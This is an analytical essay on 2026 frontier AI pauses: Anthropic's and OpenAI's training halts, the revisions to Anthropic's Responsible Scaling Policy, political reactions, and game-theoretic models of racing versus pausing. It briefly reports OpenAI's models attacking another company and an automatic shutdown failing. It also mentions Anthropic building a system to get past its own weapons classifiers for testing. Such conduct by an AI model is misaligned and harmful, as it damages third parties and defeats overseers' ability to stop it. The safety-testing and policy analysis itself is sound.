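Anthropic's November measures included both large and small sacrifices. It moved more than 100 technical employees from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment, security and monitoring, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It also kept its smaller research projects going, and Amodei expected them to recover some of the delay, though far from all of it. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, while Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait gives up little, and it is a weaker signal because Anthropic could have chosen the longer one without a law.

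### The pauses or the incidents?

Most of the political response seems to have come from the incidents and faster AI progress, and would probably have happened without the pauses. The dates are the best evidence for this. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that Anthropic asked in June for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Hassabis proposed an industry standards body in mid-July, a week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The employees published their letter a week after that disclosure and three weeks before OpenAI announced a pause. By 7 August, news outlets were reporting a White House plan to vet frontier models before release, which Siegler thought might in effect slow the industry.

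In September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development: AI's growing contribution to building its successors, and the Hugging Face incident. He didn't mention OpenAI's pause. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, also starts its explanation of the wider change in opinion with the Hugging Face hack. It then cites new evidence of people trying to misuse AI for biological weapons, and the cumulative effect of scientists' warnings and people's own experience with AI.

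The pauses may have made the calls for a slowdown more believable. When Altman endorsed pacing in September, OpenAI had recently stopped some of its own training, so it was harder to dismiss him as unwilling to make the sacrifices a slowdown requires. But the incident gave him a reason both to stop training and to endorse pacing, so it is difficult to tell how much the pause itself added to his credibility.

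Anthropic's November delay is a cleaner test because no new incident came with it, so any response from rivals or governments in the coming months is more likely to be a reaction to the company's choice. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic the next day, but that reception concerned Amodei's proposals for legislation more than the delay, and a day is too short to judge.

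### Chips, publicity and favourable rules

Sceptics have offered less flattering explanations for the pauses and the calls to slow down. In the dollar example, a chip shortage lowers the cost C, while good publicity and favourable rules raise the reward R. Any of these could make a pause attractive to a lab that isn't worried.

OpenAI was short of computing capacity in September and limited new subscriptions. The shortage probably made its second pause, that month, less of a sacrifice, but it probably didn't cause the pause. A company that simply needed chips could have cut back its training quietly, without announcing that its automatic shutdown had failed. The shortage also came after the release of Astra, so it can't explain the first pause in the summer.

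A chip shortage could also have contributed to Anthropic's delay, since the company has never shown that the chips for its November run were ready. A shortage is a weaker explanation for the staff transfers. A late pre-training run might leave the pre-training team with little to do, but Anthropic also moved people who worked on reinforcement learning and inference.

The publicity explanation has better support. Amodei says Anthropic uses its reputation to recruit, and that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. This is evidence that caution brings a commercial reward. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that it was winning the AI race at the time and presenting investors with a potential market of $30 trillion. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise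 It Could Afford* made a similar complaint about June, when Anthropic called for a slowdown three days after moving to go public, though the blogger admitted that a timeline cannot show intentions.

Publicity can't be the whole explanation, because some of it was bad. OpenAI had to describe how its models attacked another company. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's September essay, when Anthropic was about to sell its own. The timing of the November announcement gives the sceptics more support. Lotz noted that it came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. If investors didn't know about the delay when they bought, the company avoided a lower price for its new shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

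David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made the strongest accusation about regulation. On 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that a refusal would expose the campaign as "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Large labs can afford mandatory testing and audits more easily than small ones, and a leading company benefits from rules that preserve the current ranking. Amodei had written that coordination would give labs time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

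Amodei's November plan counts somewhat against this explanation. It would make federal law a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and it would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the new rules. A company seeking protection would more naturally ask for one weak national law and immunity from lawsuits. Anthropic also did part of what Sacks demanded by delaying a large training run before any law required it. But the cost of that delay is small compared with the value of rules that could shape the industry for years, so the delay doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

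### How rivals, governments, staff, investors and the public responded

Rivals responded mostly with statements. The leaders of Google and Musk's lab endorsed Amodei's call, but neither company has announced a training pause of its own. Anthropic did stop some training in the summer, but it gave its own incidents as the reason, not OpenAI's example.

Trump did not accept the labs' behaviour as evidence of danger. In Ireland on 13 September, he blamed "negative forces" for fears about "things that won't happen" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*) and insisted that the United States keep its lead over China. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reasoning that whoever wins with AI wins. On 14 September he wrote that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" to control AI (CBS News, *Trump dismisses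 push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). When OpenAI stopped training again later that month, he said that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

Part of the problem was that the signal came from Anthropic. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社) reported that the company had fallen out with the administration earlier in the year, after refusing to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain threat. A president who already distrusted Amodei could easily see a call for caution as another attempt to obstruct him, and a longer pause might not have changed that.

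The Trump administration nevertheless took some steps towards oversight. In late September it reached a voluntary accord with the main US developers, and it agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither step required a slowdown, and no public evidence connects the hotline to OpenAI's pause.

Congress reacted more to the warnings, and did so before Amodei's essay. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that both it and OpenAI were developing powerful AI irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Within days, lawmakers were urging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, still judged major legislation unlikely before a serious incident. By December members had formed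 a bipartisan caucus on AI and were preparing for the new Congress in January.

Berkowitz saw no comparable debate about stopping in China, and Garekar said the government was following its own course on regulation. A pause by an American company is a confusing signal to China. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the US export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. He has also written that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that his plan is meant to preserve that lead, even if they accept that he is worried.

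Coxon's resignation is also the clearest sign of how staff saw the pauses. By 8 September both companies had disclosed that they had stopped some training, and he still thought neither was responsible enough. Employees know more than outsiders about what a company gives up by pausing, so their scepticism deserves some weight, though one resignation can't represent thousands of people.

Investors sold AI shares in response to the September calls. They may have expected lower revenue, stricter regulation or both, so the sales don't show that they believed the safety warnings. Anthropic still went public two months later.

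Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The poll didn't ask about pauses, but people who hold both views have reason to prefer an externally enforced rule to a company's promise to stop.

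## How long do promises to pause last?

The best-known promise by an AI company to pause lasted 29 months. Anthropic made it on 19 September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and withdrew it on 24 February 2026. Nothing public suggests that the promise ever stopped a training run. Anthropic did hold back training twice in 2026, after it had dropped the promise.

### The 2023 pledge

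Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. Scaling included better algorithms as well as more computing power, so under the policy the company could not have paused only its large training runs while improving its models in other ways.

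Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities every three months and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It intended the tests to trigger before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered one and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, the company would stop training while it checked whether the test had been too strict. If the danger was real, it wouldn't resume training until the safeguards were in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

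Anthropic could loosen these rules substantially in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and in a footnote Anthropic rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. Even without an emergency, the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on such changes.

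### A wider escape clause

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024 and made competition a possible reason for lowering safeguards. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because its models would add little to the total risk. It would then also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Before this change, the promise had been in place for just under 13 months without depending on competitors' behaviour.

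Anthropic made a pause less likely in other ways. It could now use temporary safeguards while it prepared the full set, and it expected that stronger restrictions would "rarely" be necessary. It extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped its promise to plan its finances around a pause.

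In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another 2023 promise, to define the tests for each safety level before training models that had reached the level below. Two months later, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the ASL-3 safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of retreating from its 2023 commitments. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Its summary gave readers no reason to expect an exception for competitors.

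### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards but moved some stricter future ones, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states, to the industry list. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

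Two kinds of document replaced the pledge. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the dangers of Anthropic's models and explain why the company is going ahead. If the justification relies partly on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with target dates. One goal was to build an internal system that could get past Anthropic's weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

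The new goals can lead Anthropic to build safeguards on time. But if it misses a goal, it only has to report the failure, whereas under the old policy a missing safeguard could stop training.

### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the policy covers Anthropic's competitors. Its wording on delays was the same in April, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, and in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic makes three promises:

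- **If it has a clear lead.** Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes its lead is significant.
- **If its rivals are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its own highly capable models as needed until it does.
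- **If one rival has a better safeguard.** The promise to try to match it, described earlier, does not require any delay.

These promises leave a large gap. If Anthropic is level with two rivals, one careful and one careless, it has no duty to delay, because it has no lead and not all its rivals are careful. The leading companies were nearly level in late 2026, so this is the most relevant case. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

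Anthropic's promise to pause is temporary even if it has a clear lead. In the earlier example, the lab has a three-month lead and its rival catches up after four months. In that lab's position, Anthropic could resume before then, once it judged its remaining lead insignificant. It has not said how many weeks of lead it would consider insignificant.

Much also depends on the definition of "highly capable", which covers any model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In April this meant that AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that progress was twice as fast as it would be without AI. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* narrowed the second test so that a model does not meet it if overall progress is steady or slowing, no matter how much slower progress would have been without AI.

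Suppose a chip shortage halves the pace of progress, and AI's contribution to research then doubles it, returning it to its original level. The model might have crossed the threshold under the April wording, but not under the July wording. Anthropic argues that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't resemble. This is a fair argument, but the change also postpones when the promises to delay begin. METR found a recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that the definition could soon matter.

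In April Anthropic added a sentence to make clear that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It would "strongly consider" doing so even where the appendix did not require it. This allowed the company to pause but did not commit it to doing so, and it used that freedom in November. The new delay also had a loose condition. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

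Outsiders can't easily check a condition like that, and press accounts even differed on what Anthropic had paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a halt to general releases, although the delay applied to training. In the same essay, Amodei said more broadly that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he named no test for deciding that.

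### Why the pledge went

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem involving less cautious rivals, a worry it repeated in June. Futurism quoted Jared Kaplan telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

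Anthropic also found the thresholds less useful than it had hoped. It had expected that when a model crossed one, this would help persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high either. The US government had also shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and some of the safeguards planned for later models looked impossible without government help. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to be achievable, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

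Williams and Freund explain that the old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

These reasons are stronger for the distant future than for February 2026. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule before it had to choose whether to follow it. That is more honest than making a promise and breaking it under pressure. But a public promise shows commitment only if the company expects to suffer for abandoning it, and Anthropic withdrew this one when keeping it began to look likely to hurt the company.

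### Broken trust and a mixed verdict

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding.

Anthropic itself had encouraged that impression. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, it said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and described the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable part. Karnofsky has since called the commitments "implied", which has some basis, because Anthropic wrote in its 2023 announcement that the system "implicitly requires" a pause. But the policy itself also contained the plain words "We commit to pause training".

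The loss of trust affected how people heard Anthropic's later calls for restraint. In June it proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI, which would require the leading labs to join and prove they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). He based this on Amodei's writings, so the dropped pledge may not have been his reason.

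Williams and Freund gave a mixed verdict in March on Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. They disliked it at first because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and gave other companies an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible warning, while a report that admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. They later became more positive. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, use its escape clause and play down its own contribution to the danger, or drop the pledge openly, and they preferred the last option.

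The strongest part of the analysis compares where the two policies start. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and adds stricter ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same result when everyone is well informed. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, the old policy favoured keeping the strict safeguards, while the new one favours carrying on with the weaker ones.

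Williams and Freund had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and its pauses in 2026 are evidence against that. But those pauses lasted weeks, whereas the pledge could have required it to stop for as long as a safeguard was missing.

### OpenAI's version of the clause

Ten months before Anthropic dropped the pledge, OpenAI had made its own safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has built or released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

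Anthropic's 2024 clause was looser than OpenAI's because it could apply before the rival's model existed and set no minimum level of protection. OpenAI's minimum could still be low, since it only had to be more careful than the rival, which might have almost no safeguards. A single careless developer could therefore have given both companies grounds to relax their standards, even if they trusted each other.

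### What brings restraint to an end

Some pauses end because the company has met its own condition, as when OpenAI restarted training in October 2026. Such a pause can be short and still achieve its purpose, as long as the condition was demanding.

Competition ended some voluntary pauses, such as Google's and Anthropic's decisions to hold back their chatbots. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because of competition that it expected but had not yet faced.

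There is little evidence that investors make companies abandon promises to pause, though they are an obvious possible cause. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, nine months after the company dropped its pledge, and no public evidence connects the two. When Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, its shares rose by about 7% as the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), though rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption may have contributed. Investors might react very differently to a pause that cut the company's revenue for a year. They can also push for restraint, as Monsanto's did over sterile seeds.

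A regulator can take over a voluntary pause and extend it, as the FDA did within about a week at bluebird and Intellia. No regulator has done so in AI, though OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want governments involved. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic plans to publish policy proposals on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). It will decide that same month whether to extend its delay.

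A change of management can weaken a promise too. Monsanto narrowed its promise on sterile seeds after Robert Shapiro, who made it, had left. But Amodei led Anthropic both when it made its pledge and when it withdrew it. Slashdot relays TIME's report that he and the board approved the new policy unanimously. Nobody outside the company could block that policy. By contrast, a company that uses the Broad Institute's editing tools under licence can't remove the ban on germ-line use by itself.

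The table includes halted work, withheld products and promises. AI training pauses with a known length lasted days or weeks, while companies withheld AI models for months. The cases that lasted decades involve products that few customers wanted.

| Restraint | Began | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's vaccine trials | September 2020 | Up to 6 days, then 41 more in the US | Regulators allowed a restart |
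| bluebird's gene therapy trials | February 2021 | About 1 week, then about 15 weeks on hold | The FDA lifted its hold |
| Intellia's nex-z trials | October 2025 | Up to 1 week, then 3–5 months on hold | The FDA lifted its holds |
| OpenAI's second training pause | September 2026 | 11 days | OpenAI judged its safeguards ready |
| OpenAI's first training pause | July or early August 2026 | 2 weeks | OpenAI resumed in stages |
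| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | July 2026 | Up to 39 days | OpenAI had the evidence it wanted |
| OpenAI's risky research jobs | July 2026 | More than 5 weeks for some | OpenAI reviewed each job |
| OpenAI's work on Astra outside new controls | August 2026 | Not public | Work could resume under the controls |
| OpenAI's model for very long tasks | Not public | Not public | OpenAI added tests and monitoring |
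| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Possibly permanent | Unclear |
| Anthropic's summer training pause | Summer 2026 | Several weeks | Not public |
| Anthropic's next pre-training run | November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Decision due in January 2027 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 9 weeks for general use; almost 8 months so far for hacking skills | Anthropic released a version with blocks |
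| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | 9 months | OpenAI completed its staged release |
| The first Claude | Summer 2022 | 7–9 months | Anthropic launched it after ChatGPT |
| Google's LaMDA chatbot | May 2021 | 22 months | Google launched Bard after ChatGPT |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | July 1974 | 7 months to the Asilomar meeting, 23 to the NIH rules | Funders' rules replaced it |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | 29 months | Anthropic withdrew it |
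| Police facial recognition (IBM, Amazon, Microsoft) | June 2020 | At least 3 years | No announced end |
| Heritable gene editing | March 2015 | About 9 years | Start-ups entered |
| VERVE-101 | April 2024 | Permanent | Verve switched to VERVE-102 |
| Monsanto's modified wheat | May 2004 | 22 years so far | Nobody has sold it |
| Monsanto's sterile seeds | October 1999 | 27 years so far | Nobody has sold them |

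## Is it better to stop alone, to stop on conditions or to keep the lead?

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on what its rivals do, which it often can't find out. Any lab considering a pause faces the same difficulty. A lab can stop whatever its rivals do, stop for a while and extend the pause only if they join, or keep going and save its lead for a pause when AI is more dangerous. Several prominent writers on AI argued about these options in November 2026. A small game makes it easier to see which facts they disagreed about.

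### Two labs that can pause or race

Suppose two equally advanced labs each choose whether to pause or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one lab's score for each outcome. The score covers everything the lab cares about, such as profit and safety.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

If q is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing scores 4q on average and racing scores 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Pausing therefore scores at least as well as racing only if q is at least 2/3. A lab that puts the chance at 50% should race, even though a joint pause is its preferred outcome.

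If racing past a paused rival is worth 5 instead of 3, racing scores 2 + 3q. That is more than the 4q from pausing for any possible q, so racing is always the better choice. This version is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes whether the race to build AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) fits this model. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

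A lab can also pause as a trial, then resume if its rival doesn't join. Suppose a failed trial scores 1.5 instead of 0, because the lab loses only a little ground. With the original payoffs, pausing then scores 1.5 + 2.5q and is worthwhile if q is at least 1/3, which is half the confidence the lab would need if it couldn't resume.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a trial pause still doesn't benefit the lab if the rival has already decided what to do. But a rival that can respond has a new reason to join. If the lab stops indefinitely, the rival scores 5 by racing on and 4 by joining. If the lab is going to resume, the rival still scores 4 by joining but perhaps only 2.5 by racing on, because it will soon face a competitor again. A conditional pause can therefore succeed where an open-ended one would fail. But either lab could later restart in secret and score 5, so each needs a way to check on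 the other.

Unlike the lab in this game, real labs have several rivals. If four rivals decide independently, each must be about 90% likely to pause for there to be a 2/3 chance that all of them will. The game also leaves out who is ahead, how long the pause lasts and what the lab learns during it. The scores are invented, and they reflect the public's interests only as far as the lab cares about them.

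### What a lead buys in formal models

The best-known model of how a lead affects safety comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

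When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, for a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, the leader has a 60% chance of succeeding, which is worth 0.5 to the second team. Both options are worth 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut its safety and overtake.

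The model doesn't include pauses, but a pause that halved the lead to 0.15 would also halve the leader's safety level, raising the chance of disaster to 70%. This supports keeping a lead. Halving the enmity would help as much as doubling the lead, and having fewer teams usually helps too. The chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five when enmity is 1, capabilities are spread between 0 and 1, and the teams know nothing about them. If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, their chance of disaster rises to 67%.

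The teams in that model choose once and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The results depend on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, both firms race, and a lasting joint slowdown from a tie is not stable.
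- At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing (holding development to the speed of safety knowledge) can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- If the danger is high, a race by both firms is no longer stable. The leader gains by pausing briefly even against a rival that never stops.

In one example from the middle range, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe. If the rival keeps racing and the first firm resumes, the first firm earns only about 1.5% less than it would have by racing throughout. My illustrative loss of a quarter, from 2 to 1.5, would then be much too pessimistic, though the true figure depends on profits and risks that nobody has measured.

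Secrecy makes joint restraint harder. If a firm's internal models become visible only after a delay, it can build a large lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. Information about a rival's progress reduces the danger here because these firms can react to what they see, whereas it increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

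*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that if a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, the prospect of it doesn't affect their decisions, leaving only the fear of being beaten. That follows if somebody will build the dangerous system anyway, but not if a joint pause could prevent it. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma above, both labs also face an expected loss of 3 unless both pause. Pausing is then worthwhile for a lab if the chance that the other will pause too is at least one half.

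*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between three labs, using illustrative numbers. If the labs race, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field within 18 months. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power goes to research, this would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. This is evidence against stopping alone, but the model can't test a conditional pause, because each lab picks one share of computing power for research and keeps it.

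*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives conditional pauses some support. Its human participants took their opponent's previous choice into account, so restraint can influence a competitor. They also chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. A lab that pauses when its competitors don't, and resumes in second place, may therefore be less careful than before. However, the participants were playing a simplified game and didn't risk losing a company.

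### Does a careful lab make the race safer?

Scott Alexander's post "Against SURA" started the November dispute. Alexander ranked his preferences in a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He would most like everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. Failing that, he wants the companies most concerned about alignment to arrange one among themselves. If neither works, he opposes pressing the better side to "unilaterally surrender".

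Alexander calls his fallback Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sets out its steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, the careful companies race now to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, they pause together and concentrate on making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

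Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes would come from the fallback. He considers this Alexander's strongest point. He disagrees that calls to stop must damage the fallback. Extreme calls could, but he tentatively expects reasonable ones to help on balance. His position depends on how labs and the public respond to the pressure.

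Buterin's more basic objection is that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the race, since both would have people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI first. If every side reasons this way, they all accelerate. He draws on earlier essays in which Alexander himself urged people to prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone.

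Suppose a careful lab would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it finished first, and a careless lab 50%. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 40%, so the careful lab makes the race safer by taking part. But if its presence speeds up the race and adds more than ten percentage points to the risk at both labs, everyone would be safer if it dropped out. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually increase the danger, and Gan found that more labs make each one race harder. Both results support Buterin's position, though neither model includes a lab that would stay careful under pressure.

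Alexander replied by analogy that he would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace answered with cases in which the better side's plan is also dangerous. In one, an AI safety company switches to building a doomsday device because it considers itself more upstanding and slightly more careful than its competitor. The two sets of analogies rest on different beliefs about what happens if the careful side wins. A Ukrainian victory would not itself threaten Ukraine, but a careful lab could still lose control of what it built.

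Some supporters of stopping treat the odds as secondary because they think it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, whatever anyone else does. Mowshowitz leans this way, although he doesn't hold a strictly rule-based view of ethics and says there could be a very good reason to continue. Someone who accepts the rule without exceptions doesn't need the 2/3 threshold or evidence about who is ahead to decide whether to stop.

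Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, thinks this moral stance makes AI's critics less persuasive. If critics treat everyone who works at a lab as a bad person, companies will assume that the warnings are a tactic and that no safeguard would satisfy the critics. But Mowshowitz thinks that resigning with a public warning obviously works. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September gives this view some support, because lawmakers were calling for action on AI within days. Other warnings came out in the same period, though, so those calls can't be attributed to his resignation alone.

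### Is a lead worth more later?

Keeping a lead makes sense only if the lab can do more good with it later, and Decker argues that it can. He says monitoring and delays cost money, which a company can afford to spend only if it is ahead of at least some competitors and has some market power. If the leaders stopped now, he argues, the labs behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, so he thinks a pause now would waste the lead. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though he says this did not influence his views.

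He compares a pause now with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, which he considers silly in hindsight. The comparison is weak evidence about leads, because OpenAI gave up almost nothing by holding back GPT-2. It is better evidence that people can misjudge how dangerous a model is.

Suppose a month of safety work would cut the chance of disaster by two percentage points now, or by five just before the most dangerous stage. Waiting is better only if the lab is more than 40% likely to still have the month then and to use it for safety. A single lab can hardly count on that, because the leading US companies are so close in capability. It would also have to recognise the right moment and put safety ahead of the profits from its best product yet.

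A group of careful labs has a better chance, because it doesn't matter which member is ahead. But the group's lead lasts only until the best lab outside it catches up. If Meta had stayed outside in April 2026, the lead would have lasted about ten weeks at most. A group that included every leading US lab could use their lead over China, which is probably six to nine months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a model in which a leader can pause for about 12 months before a follower six months behind overtakes it. But the model takes a 12-month catch-up time as an input, so it provides little independent evidence that a leader would have that long.

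It is also unclear whether late safety work is worth more than early work. Gan's main calibration assumes that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge whenever it happens. Each month cuts all the danger still to come by about 8%, so earlier work protects against more of it. In practice, the amount learned per month probably varies. Tests of how a model behaves have to wait until the model exists, and stronger models may help with the research. There is less reason to postpone secure training environments and systems for stopping a job, which are useful as soon as they are ready.

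Decker also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause that lasts until then would be permanent. This is a good objection to an open-ended pause, but it also applies to his own plan, since a lab using up its lead wouldn't know when it had done enough. He could reply that the lead gives a lab time to improve monitoring, which helps even without certainty about alignment.

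If Lifland is right that making AI safe requires many years of slowdown, no lab's lead is long enough, whether the lab uses it now or later. The halt he wants is in effect a conditional pause by the United States. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

### How likely must a match be?

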